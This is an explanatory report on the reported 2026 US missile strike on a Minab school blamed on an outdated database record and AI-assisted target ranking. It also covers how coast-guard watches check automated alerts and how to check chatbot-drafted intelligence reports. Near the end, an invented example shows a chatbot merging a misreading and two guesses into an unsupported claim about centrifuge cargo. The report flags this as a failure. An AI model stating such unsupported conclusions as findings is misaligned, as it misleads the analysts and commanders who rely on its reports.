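US and NATO doctrine puts several checks between a proposed target and a strike, and each can catch a different kind of mistake. None of them stopped American missiles from hitting an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. A likely reason is that most of the reviewers depended on the same out-of-date record.

### The checks in order

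The main US targeting doctrine, Joint Publication 3-60, describes a cycle of six phases, which are set out in *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike. A commander sets objectives, the staff develop and prioritise targets, and planners work out which weapons would suit each target. The commander then decides what to strike and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the missions, and analysts assess the results.

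NATO's targeting doctrine has nearly the same six phases. But NATO forces belong to many countries, and each country can keep its own forces out of a strike that its law or policy forbids. A target may therefore get several legal reviews, although the lawyers may all be reading the same file.

Staff call that file a target folder. It gives the site's location, its function and the intelligence behind both. The main checks are these, though staff often do some of them at the same time:

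| Check | Who does it | What they see | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | Intelligence analysts and targeteers (staff trained to analyse targets) | Database records, imagery, intercepted signals | Wrong location or function |
| Target vetting | Intelligence reviewers, often from outside the team that proposed the target | The sources behind the folder | Weak or outdated intelligence |
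| Target validation | Targeteers and operations staff | The folder, the commander's aims, the rules of engagement | A genuine military site that the plan doesn't need or the rules protect |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | The folder and the expected gain and harm | An attack that would be unlawful on the stated facts |
| Civilian-harm estimate | Targeteers, sometimes with civilian-harm specialists | Weapon effects, nearby buildings, likely population | Too large a weapon or a bad time of day |
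| Positive identification | Aircrew, drone operators or analysts | Live video or the latest image | The wrong object, or one that has moved or changed |
| Commander's approval | The officer with authority to strike | A briefing on all of the above | A gain too small for the risk |

AI is used mainly at the start, when Maven combines the records, ranks possible targets and suggests weapons. It can also estimate a weapon's blast radius, according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026). Defense One (2026) notes that US policy still requires people to select every target. But software may have moved the site up the list, summarised the evidence and calculated the likely damage before a lawyer or commander opens the folder.

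Vetting is the check most likely to expose an outdated classification, because its reviewers go back to the intelligence behind the label in the target folder. Yet The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes vetting as optional under current US doctrine. Just Security reads the doctrine more strictly, saying that target data must be current and that targeting officers must review intelligence from all sources, not just accept a label inherited from a database. Both descriptions could be right if verification is compulsory but the formal vetting procedure is optional. A command could then skip the procedure and later struggle to show that anyone had verified the target.

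The later checks are much worse at finding a false classification. Staff validating a target compare it with the commander's aims and with a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. If a database lists a school as a naval facility and the no-strike list omits it, the target passes easily. A lawyer relying on the same information can apply the law correctly and still approve an attack on the school. According to Just Security, military lawyers work at each level of command, but a legal review based on the old classification would not have revealed the error at Minab.

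A civilian-harm estimate can go wrong in the same way. It mostly covers people near the target and civilians planners already expect inside it. Someone who believes a building is an empty military store will estimate few civilian deaths there, however carefully they model the blast.

Positive identification offers another chance to catch a mistake because someone looks at the object itself. US forces generally want reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful target. A drone operator watching live video might notice a playground, but a cruise missile flying to stored coordinates has no pilot who could turn back, so identification depends on how recently someone examined an image of the site.

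The commander usually sees the shortest version of the evidence. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that commanders who rely on intelligence services must still assess how reliable their intelligence is. They can do this only if the briefing gives the age of the intelligence as well as its conclusion.

### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

In US doctrine, deliberate targets are those that planners choose in advance, and dynamic targets are those that forces find too late for the normal planning cycle, such as a missile launcher driving out of a tunnel. For a dynamic target, the cell has to find the object, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, attack and assess the result, sometimes within minutes. Vetting, validation and legal advice still apply, but a few people on one call may have to do all three while watching the same video.

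The evidence for a dynamic target is usually fresh but ambiguous. In August 2021, US forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation of the Minab strike, Los Angeles Times, 2026). For a deliberate target, reviewers may have had years to gather evidence, but some of it may be years old.

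Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the base at Minab would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had built over decades. He adds that the military's AI is mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets, not to re-examine fixed ones already on a list.

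People would normally review planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw an anomaly, they would ask for computer vision software to check satellite images from different dates for changes. This software was best at detecting changes, but it was used only after a person suspected one, and a new wall looks normal to someone who has never seen the site without it.

### The strike on the school

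The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to Livingstone. Besides the barrier that had separated the building from the base by 2016, Just Security lists other changes: the watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink decoration on the walls. The school had been visible online for years.

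The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the Pentagon's targeting databases, still classified the building as part of the military site. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Other staff looked at the building several times over the years without updating its classification, according to The Decoder.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, its age can't fully explain the mistake, because a commercial satellite picture from 2018 already showed the school's painted walls, football pitch and play markings. An image from about 2019 should have revealed the school if it was sharp enough and somebody examined it closely. Reviewers may also have trusted the database entry and hardly used the image.

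The database had known problems. The Pentagon built the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) in the 1980s, and it still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned of long-standing deficiencies.

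In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack on Iran. Negotiations had just collapsed, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting. The IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. The Los Angeles Times says that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

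If Albergotti's sources are right, the school site was already on a list, and Maven probably helped move it into the first day's attack. In that case, "recommended" can mislead by suggesting that an AI system found the school and mistook it for a base. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a different early account. One of its sources said the target list described the building as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the area. Later accounts agree on an IRGC facility.

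According to Amnesty International UK, air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor said a missile hit the school an hour later. Just Security puts the strike between about 10.00 and 10.45, with 170 to 264 pupils present. It reports three missiles in rapid succession, while Bloomberg's sources describe two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Just Security also reports that after the first impact, the principal moved the children to an inner prayer room and began calling parents, and that the next missile hit that room. Nobody has publicly established whether there was time to reconsider between launches, or whether the military had programmed all the missiles in advance.

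Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law* reports Amnesty's finding that guided weapons directly hit both the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, so the school was not simply caught in the blast from a strike on the base. The direct hit is much more consistent with the school being wrongly classified as a target than with a missile missing.

### How many people died

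The death toll is still disputed. Early figures came largely from Iranian state media, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer and KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. In April, Minab's general prosecutor gave a detailed breakdown, reported in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). The investigative outlet Drop Site News later made its own count, described in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a figure from a UN mission.

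| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | At least 175 | "Many" | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 | KSL |
| UN and Iranian officials | At least 168 | Over 100 under the age of 12 | Livingstone |
| Minab's general prosecutor | 156 | 120 | DeCamp |
| Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 | WBOI |
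| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |
| UN mission | 157 | Not given | EconoTimes |

The total of 182 adds the 168 children and 14 teachers in KSL's report. Livingstone gives 168 as the total killed, so a reporter may have mistaken that total for the number of children.

The later counts are lower and closer together. The prosecutor listed 156 dead: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty International also counts 156 dead, including 120 children. However, these counts may not be independent. Iran's internet shutdown prevented Amnesty from speaking directly to witnesses during its first investigation, so it may have relied on official lists. Drop Site's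 count is a more useful check because it interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers, but its figures for children and teachers are the same as the prosecutor's. The best-supported total is about 156.

### Whether anyone vetted the target

Central Command reviewed its targets before the attack on Iran, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but that expectation doesn't show that vetting took place. "Reviewed" could mean that staff checked coordinates and weapons without going back to the intelligence.

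CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian target records were outdated and needed review. Senior commanders reportedly approved strikes anyway. Straight Arrow News's summary attributes this to three sources, two of whom said the commanders went ahead for "expediency" and that their decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were built into the platform staff used to develop targets.

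Such a warning shows only that a record is old, and most decades-old entries for barracks probably still describe barracks. A commander who saw the same warning on hundreds of records might therefore have discounted it, although public accounts don't give the number. But the old records were the ones that needed vetting, and even a command in a hurry could have postponed the strikes that depended on them, because a school building can't move.

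By then, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. These teams, whose review is optional, normally map civilian life around a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody on the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because the command chose not to involve them in planning. Bloomberg says it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. It might have, since mapping nearby civilians means looking at sources outside the military database.

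The military was short of targeting staff as well as civilian protection staff. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. Even so, he thinks a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### Was it the database, the people or the AI?

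The best-supported explanation is that people used a bad record. A preliminary military inquiry found that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data, the New York Times (2026) reported in March. Later reports of the full inquiry describe the same problem. The US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map, which shows that a bad record can cause such a disaster without modern AI.

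Albergotti goes further and blames humans, not AI, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or even an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument for using AI to check old targets, but it does not clear the system that Central Command used, because software able to find the school would not have helped if nobody asked it to search.

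His article also appeared in March, six months before Bloomberg's account of the inquiry. Officials involved in that inquiry said some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir denies that it is responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users often come to understand a tool in a way that differs from the contract.

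If the officials are right, the staff treated the absence of an alert as evidence that the record was sound, a form of over-reliance that leads to omission errors. CNN's sources describe the opposite failure, in which commanders saw warnings and ignored them. Both could have happened in the same operation if the people who saw the warnings were not the people who expected Maven to raise them. It is harder to explain how the targeting platform could contain warnings while Maven's users received none. The warnings may have been in a different program, or they may have disappeared when the records moved into Maven, but public accounts don't settle this.

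Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. Just Security similarly suggests that Maven may have passed on an old classification with "a false aura of analytical confidence". The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage of review.

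Each additional approval justifies more confidence in a target only if it brings new evidence. Suppose a record that describes a building as a naval base has a 5% chance of being wrong. If five people read the record and agree with it, the chance is still 5%, because they have learned nothing new about the building. If one of them looks at a recent photograph, the chance can change a great deal. A folder with five approvals looks much safer than a folder with one, even when all five people read the same record.

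The remaining dispute is about what would have happened without Maven. The IRGC's navy was a high priority, so a smaller, slower campaign might still have struck the same compound on the first day. Reviewers had also missed the problem for years when they had no war to prepare for. But without Maven, planners might not have been able to prepare 1,000 targets in days, and each target on a shorter list could have received more attention. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who say that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

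The database failure appears in every serious account of the inquiry. Over-reliance on Maven is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous descriptions of findings that outsiders can't read. There is no good evidence that AI independently chose to attack the school. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it is unclear what that person knew.

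### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. President Trump nevertheless suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The full investigation began in March, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months.

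In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon personnel that the report on the Iran school strike would stay private until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It was still unpublished on 23 October, and there is no known release from the weeks after the election.

A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The 30 days would start only when the Pentagon considered the report complete, and in October it still described the investigation as ongoing. The bill would not require the Pentagon to inform the public. The Senate's draft seeks to force the release of the report.

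A UN fact-finding mission already concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. But outside investigators can't establish from satellite images who opened the target folder, how long they looked at it or which warnings they dismissed. The Pentagon's records are probably the only evidence of those details.

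### Can a second AI check be independent?

Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's September report, says the command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command also added more open-source information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

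A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it does not show how well the checks work, because nobody has published how many wrong targets they missed or how many correct ones they flagged by mistake. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike.

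The value of a second check depends heavily on what information it uses. Suppose a command has 1,000 planned targets, of which 20 are wrong, and its human reviewers catch ten. An AI check that catches 80% of the remaining errors would leave two. But suppose eight of those ten errors got past the reviewers because every record in the database agreed on the wrong classification. If the AI check uses only those records, it will find no inconsistency in the eight cases. If it catches the usual 80% of the other two errors, it will catch one or two, leaving eight or nine wrong targets.

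False alarms would make this worse. If a check also flags 5% of the 980 correct targets, analysts receive 49 false alerts. An independent check would add eight true alerts, so about 14% of its alerts would be right. The check that reads the same records would add only one or two, so about 3% of its alerts would be right, and analysts would soon learn to dismiss them.

New imagery is therefore much more useful than rereading the old entry. But a check against new imagery may still depend on the database indirectly. Just Security warns that models trained on historical data can reproduce historical errors at scale. For example, if engineers had labelled training images with the DIA's classifications, a model might have learned what an IRGC building looks like from a picture of the Minab school. Showing the model the existing classification before it examines an image could also make it more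 likely to repeat that classification.

Open-source information is more independent because it comes from outside the military. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This would probably have caught the error at Minab. It would work less well for a village school with no online listing, and an army could try to protect a barracks by listing it as a clinic. A mismatch is a good reason to get a new image, but it doesn't show which source is right.

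The changes also do not fix the original database problem. Maven cannot correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World. If Maven flags a school and a commander drops the target, somebody still has to update the database separately. Otherwise, the database keeps the wrong classification, as it did after the analyst's note in 2019.

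## How a coast-guard watch checks an alert

A coast-guard watch can often radio a ship or send someone to look at it before doing anything drastic. This gives it an advantage over most of the reviewers before the Minab strike, who depended on one old record.

### A silent fishing vessel off Alaska

Project Minerva is the US Coast Guard's effort to connect its sensors, databases and crews so that it can respond to events at sea more quickly. Its planners listed the information each mission needs and worked backwards to find the gaps, according to MyCG, the service's news site. Shephard Media's *US Coast Guard pursues solutions to increase maritime domain dominance* reports that the Coast Guard has also been researching the market for technology to build a "detect-to-act" pipeline.

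*How the Coast Guard is transforming data into action at sea* (Remmers and Nasitka, 2025) gives an example from Alaska. A foreign fishing vessel has not transmitted on AIS for more than 48 hours, and satellite imagery shows a similar-looking vessel heading for a prime fishing area in US waters. Software alerts the command centre, which sends the vessel's last known location directly to the command system of a nearby cutter (a large coast-guard ship).

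They say the example is real, but they don't name the vessel, give a date or say what the cutter found. The example therefore shows how the Coast Guard wants Minerva to work, but not whether this alert was right. They also count not having to wait for "multiple calls" as a benefit, but calls give the cutter's crew a chance to ask how old the satellite image is.

### The checks in order

A careful watch could check the Alaska alert as follows. The last column applies to this example the watch roles in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Command Center Operations* (2025), the instruction that governs these centres.

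| Check | What it should establish | Who does or orders it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and quality of the data | Whether the gap is real and how old each position is | Situation watchstander, who monitors traffic |
| Innocent causes | Whether weather, repairs or poor reception explain it | Situation watchstander |
| Second sensor | Whether a ship is there, and which one | Situation watchstander for existing data, operations watchstander for a new search |
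| Vessel history | Owner, crew and past violations | Situation watchstander with intelligence staff |
| Radio call | The crew's own account | Communications watchstander, as directed |
| Aircraft or cutter | What the ship is actually doing | Operations watchstander plans it, command duty officer oversees it |

The watch first has to find out whether the ship stopped transmitting or the receivers stopped picking it up. Satellites receive some AIS messages poorly and shore stations have a limited range, as Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern* explains. If the signals of a dozen other ships in the same area were lost in the same hour, a reception problem is much more likely than a dozen crews switching off their transmitters together.

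The age of the position matters just as much. At 8 knots, a fishing vessel can travel 384 nautical miles in 48 hours, so it could be anywhere within an area of about 460,000 square nautical miles. If a satellite photographed it three hours ago, that area is only about 1,800 square nautical miles. Remmers and Nasitka don't say whether the "last known location" came from AIS or from the satellite. A cutter sent to the old AIS position probably wouldn't find the vessel. Updates may also reach the cutter late, because Coast Guard vessels often have to work with low bandwidth, according to the defence communications association AFCEA.

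Crews switch off AIS for various reasons, including to hide a good fishing spot from competitors. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (2022) estimates that deliberate disabling hides up to 6% of commercial fishing vessels' activity, or more than 4.9 million hours. The disabling was concentrated in certain areas, including waters near Argentina and West Africa, so a two-day gap may deserve more suspicion in some waters than in others. The estimate does not show how many of those crews were breaking the law.

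Checking an alert can require considerable local knowledge. In a French case described in *Detection of Abnormal Vessel Behaviours from AIS data using GeoTrackNet* (2020), experts used ships' logs, weather records and their knowledge of the area to review tracks flagged by an AI model that had learned normal traffic from past AIS data. One cargo ship with an unusual track had been on a test voyage after repairs in Brest, and another ship had slowed because of a strong headwind.

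The paper still treats such tracks as worth reporting because they are statistically unusual. That standard is reasonable for a detector, but an alert can correctly identify an unusual track and still be useless to the watch. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) argues that labels should be based on knowledge of the sea rather than mere rarity, and says that defining an anomaly is still an open problem. A command comparing two products should therefore ask whether each developer would count an alert on the test voyage as a success or a false alarm.

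The watch can check an alert against a second sensor, such as radar or a satellite. Combining contacts from these sensors with AIS can significantly improve detection, according to *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part II* (2020). Uncrewed vessels can also help. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) announced that uncrewed vessels with radar and cameras would operate on the Great Lakes in the summer of 2026, under round-the-clock human supervision.

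Radar can confirm that a ship is there without showing which ship it is. In the Alaska example, the satellite shows only a vessel that looks similar to the silent one. If ten vessels of that type fish in the area and nothing else distinguishes them, there is a one-in-ten chance that it is the silent vessel. A hull number would be far better evidence, and Murray says computer vision can read markings on vessels.

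Remmers and Nasitka rightly say that commanders need to know a vessel's ownership and past violations as well as its position. That history can mislead, though. The violations may date from a previous owner, and inspectors have had more chances to find violations on a boat they have boarded ten times than on one they have never boarded. If the software already used the history to rank the alert, the watchstander shouldn't count it again.

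A radio call takes little effort, but the response, or lack of one, can be hard to interpret. Ordinary marine VHF radio reaches only a few tens of miles, so a ship far offshore may not hear the call. The crew may also speak another language or lie about where they are. If they are fishing illegally, the call alerts them and gives them time to haul in their nets and leave, so a watch may prefer to contact the owner or keep quiet until an aircraft arrives. The watch has no good reason to delay the call if the crew might be in danger.

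Finally, the watch sends an aircraft or a cutter to look. An aircraft can get there quickly and photograph the ship's name and nets, while a cutter's crew can inspect the catch. The people who go need to know why the watch sent them. *Towards Improving Situation Awareness of Maritime Field Operators Using Augmented Reality* (2021) says that the distance between a field operator verifying an anomaly and the control-room operator who assigned the task makes it harder to share information. It proposed an augmented-reality display, but the pilot study took place in a meadow, where conditions are very different from those on a pitching deck at night. A simpler remedy is to send the satellite image along with the coordinates, so that the crew can tell the watch if they have found a different ship.

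### Who can send the cutter

In a US sector, the command duty officer represents the sector commander and can change the day's plan to fit the commander's intent. Sector centres commonly direct the cutters assigned to them. If a sector lacks the ships or the legal authority, the case moves up to the district and then to one of two area commands. The senior command decides which centre takes charge.

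For a fishing case, the watch may also call a law enforcement duty officer for advice. The national command centre in Washington passes on headquarters approvals, called statements of no objection, but doesn't direct ships.

Boarding a vessel requires separate permission from sending a cutter to it. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state can board foreign fishing vessels to enforce its fishing laws within its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. On the high seas, it usually needs the consent of the state where the vessel is registered. The Alaska vessel was still heading towards the fishing area, so an error of a few miles in its position could change what the cutter's crew may lawfully do.

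Remmers and Nasitka go further and imagine sending intercept coordinates directly to a small boat's autopilot. The coxswain, who commands the boat, would review them first. This review is useful for checking that the route is safe, but the coxswain can't tell from coordinates alone whether they lead to the right vessel.

### How likely an alert must be before acting

The watch can rarely be certain, so it needs a rule for how much doubt to accept. Let p be the probability that the alert is true, B the benefit of acting rightly and C the cost of acting wrongly, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile on average when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

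p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C. The watch should therefore act when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

B already includes the harm that acting prevents, such as a drowning, so the watch shouldn't count the cost of a miss separately.

| Example | Cost of acting wrongly (C) | Benefit of acting rightly (B) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a rescue boat | 1 | 99 | 1% |
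| Diverting a patrol aircraft to look | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A choice with equal stakes | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Boarding a suspected poacher | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The values are judgements that a command has to make, and each row uses its own units. In the rescue example, a watch that launches on 100 alerts, each with a 1% chance of being true, should expect 99 wasted trips and one rescue. Each wasted trip loses one unit and the rescue gains 99, so the watch breaks even. At 2%, the gains far exceed the losses, although 98 of every 100 launches are still wasted. Alerts from the earlier watch with 8% precision would justify launching the boat but not boarding a suspected poacher.

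The watch can also use the rule to judge when it has checked enough. Suppose 5% of alerts like the Alaska one turn out to be illegal fishing. Each new piece of evidence raises the odds of illegal fishing according to how much more often the evidence appears with it than with innocent behaviour.

| Evidence | Times more likely if the vessel is fishing illegally | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
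| The AIS alert | Starting point | 5% |
| Satellite shows a similar vessel heading for the fishing area | 4 | 17% |
| The vessel has past violations | 2 | 30% |
| Nobody answers the radio | 1.5 | 39% |
| Aircraft photographs its nets in closed waters | 20 | 93% |

The satellite image is enough to justify diverting the aircraft, but only the photograph justifies boarding. If the aircraft instead found the nets stowed on deck, and this was ten times more likely for an innocent vessel, the probability would fall from 39% to about 6%. These figures are invented, and the calculation is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent and the starting figure is a real probability rather than an uncalibrated score of 0.05.

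A shortage of boats raises the threshold for launching. If sending the only rescue boat creates a 5% chance of missing another rescue that is also worth 99, the expected loss is about 5. This adds to the loss from a wasted launch and reduces the benefit of a correct one, so the threshold rises from 1% to about 6%. An alert that justifies a launch at a station with three boats may therefore not justify it at a station with one.

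### Rescue and law enforcement

Suppose a distress alert has a 10% chance of being true, and a perfect check would take 20 minutes, during which the benefit of a rescue would fall by a fifth. With the rescue values above, launching a boat at once is worth 9.0 on average, while waiting for the check is worth 7.9. The watch should launch at once and keep checking while the boat is under way, because it can call the boat back.

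For a boarding, by contrast, checking first is better than acting at once. If there is a 39% chance that the suspected vessel is poaching, boarding it immediately has an expected value of about −2. Waiting for a perfect check has an expected value of about 0.3, even if the delay reduces the benefit by a fifth. The cutter can follow the vessel at a distance in the meantime. A wrongful boarding can make an innocent crew lose a day's fishing, endanger people as they climb between moving vessels and lead to a diplomatic complaint.

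The Alaska fishing boat that has been silent for two days may be poaching, but it may also have lost power or sunk. If the satellite image shows a different boat, nobody has seen the silent one since its last transmission. Even a 2% chance that it is in trouble exceeds the 1% threshold for a rescue, though a rescue may do less good after 48 hours. A watch that receives an alert labelled "illegal fishing" should therefore also check for distress-beacon signals and ask the boat's owner when they last heard from the crew.

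Other cases involve both law enforcement and rescue from the start. An unregistered boat carrying migrants is a law-enforcement target, but it may also be overloaded and far from help. A ranking based only on the suspected violation could place the boat much lower than a rescue controller would.

### Searching for people in the water

Computer vision can help with one of the hardest jobs in a rescue, finding a head among waves. Murray says the software can run on the drone, so the drone doesn't have to send its video ashore. This saves bandwidth, but the watch may then see only the images the model selected. If the model misses a swimmer, nobody ashore can spot them unless the drone also transmits or stores the full video.

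A false detection can waste a few minutes by sending a boat to look at a buoy, but a missed detection can make the watch stop searching the right area too soon. Suppose planners believe there is a 50% chance that a missing sailor is in a certain area, and that a drone detects 70% of the people it flies over. If the drone searches the whole area and finds nobody, the chance that the sailor is there falls to 23%. But if waves and glare have cut the drone's detection rate to 30%, the chance is still 41%. Planners who rely on the 70% figure will then move the boats elsewhere too soon.

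Relying on test results from calm water could be dangerous in a storm. The people reviewing the detections matter too, but they have been studied much less than the software. In *Explainable Alerts for Drone Swarm-based Search and Rescue*, Andersen and Michaelsen tested whether more detail about a drone swarm's detections helped operators perform better. Eight people involved with the Danish emergency services took part in the online experiment, far too few to estimate how often operators reject a true detection.

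### When the system reports nothing

A quiet screen can mean that the sea is calm, that the software missed something or that a data feed failed an hour ago.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 after the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The navigation system continued to show estimated positions, and the officers followed them for more than a day. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) uses the case as an example of how people rely on warning systems instead of manual checks, especially when a system has been reliable. The official investigators faulted the officers for missing repeated signs that something was wrong, which can also be true but would not have helped anyone predict the accident, as the paper's explanation would have.

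Watch floors are also vulnerable at night. The U.S. Coast Guard normally requires a situation watchstander to be awake at all hours, but commanders can reduce the watch case by case. At the permitted minimum, the situation watchstander may be at home, up to an hour away, and the command duty officer may be resting nearby. The two people left awake are responsible for the radios and current cases, so watching the traffic picture is nobody's main job. If the system misses a vessel, they get no alert to prompt them to call a colleague in.

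These omissions can also be hard to find later. Watchstanders must open a case within an hour of learning of a distress or another maritime emergency, or of sending out a crew. If they dismiss an alert about a silent vessel without sending anyone, none of these triggers applies, and the alert may never enter the main case system.

### Tired watchstanders

The Coast Guard's instruction says extensive research links 12-hour shifts to more mistakes, slower reactions and disrupted sleep. It still allows these shifts, but tells commanders to consider the alternatives carefully. It also notes that people often prefer 12-hour shifts because they disrupt social life less. Watchstanders can normally work up to 84 hours in any 14 days, which is seven 12-hour watches, and units must make every effort to give them ten hours of uninterrupted rest between shifts. A unit without enough qualified people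 can ask for a waiver to run 24-hour watches.

Some centres have switched to eight-hour shifts, which have improved morale and work-life balance, according to MyCG's *Command Center Watch Schedules* (2025). The shorter shifts probably also help people stay alert, but they mean three handovers a day instead of two, and a half-checked alert can get lost at any of them. Centres could find out which effect is larger by measuring missed alerts under both schedules, but not by measuring morale.

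### What operator studies have measured

The most recent evidence comes from ships' officers, whose job is related but different. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed 66 people through a Belgian maritime academy, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Participants looked at images of ships at risk of collision and described what they would do. They then saw the same scenes with advice from an AI assistant, which showed how much the ships' speed and rudder had influenced its decision.

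Most participants in the survey said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. This is weak evidence of independent judgment, because the assistant's advice was always correct and the participants' own answers generally were too, so they had little reason to change them. Trust was about the same in a simple encounter and in crowded waters. The survey included no wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether an officer would have caught one.

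The participants were experienced, and they worried that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves and never learn to judge traffic. They also worried that faulty sensors, jamming or false GPS signals would lead to bad advice. These concerns are sensible, but they are not evidence of how often such errors happen.

Few studies, if any, have measured how often working watchstanders accept a wrong AI alert or overlook a vessel because the software didn't flag it. Much of the research on operators ashore consists of interviews, observation and small demonstrations. A planned experiment would come closer to an answer by testing how operators on a simulated ship's bridge respond to faulty automation. Its summary in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, says that evidence on trust in maritime automation "remains scarce", particularly under high-risk conditions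 in real time.

The laboratory results can't fill that gap, because Skitka's students could always check their aid against accurate gauges, while a watchstander looking for a small boat without AIS may have no equally reliable way to check an alert.

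## How to check an intelligence report written with a chatbot

A command can test a detector on thousands of labelled images and count its mistakes. A chatbot that drafts an intelligence finding often has no comparable error rate, because analysts ask it questions whose answers nobody yet knows. The reviewer also gets a fluent paragraph instead of a box on an image, which can make it hard to see where each statement came from.

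Suppose a chatbot has three documents about a ship. The cargo manifest lists "centrifugal pump parts". An old news article says the buyer once bid for a contract with Iran's nuclear programme. An intercepted call mentions a delivery but doesn't name a ship. The chatbot writes, "The ship is carrying centrifuge components for Iran's nuclear programme." None of the documents says this. The sentence combines a misreading with two guesses, and someone who sees only the sentence can't tell which parts come from the evidence.

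### The Chinese ship

That example is invented, but a similar error reportedly brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

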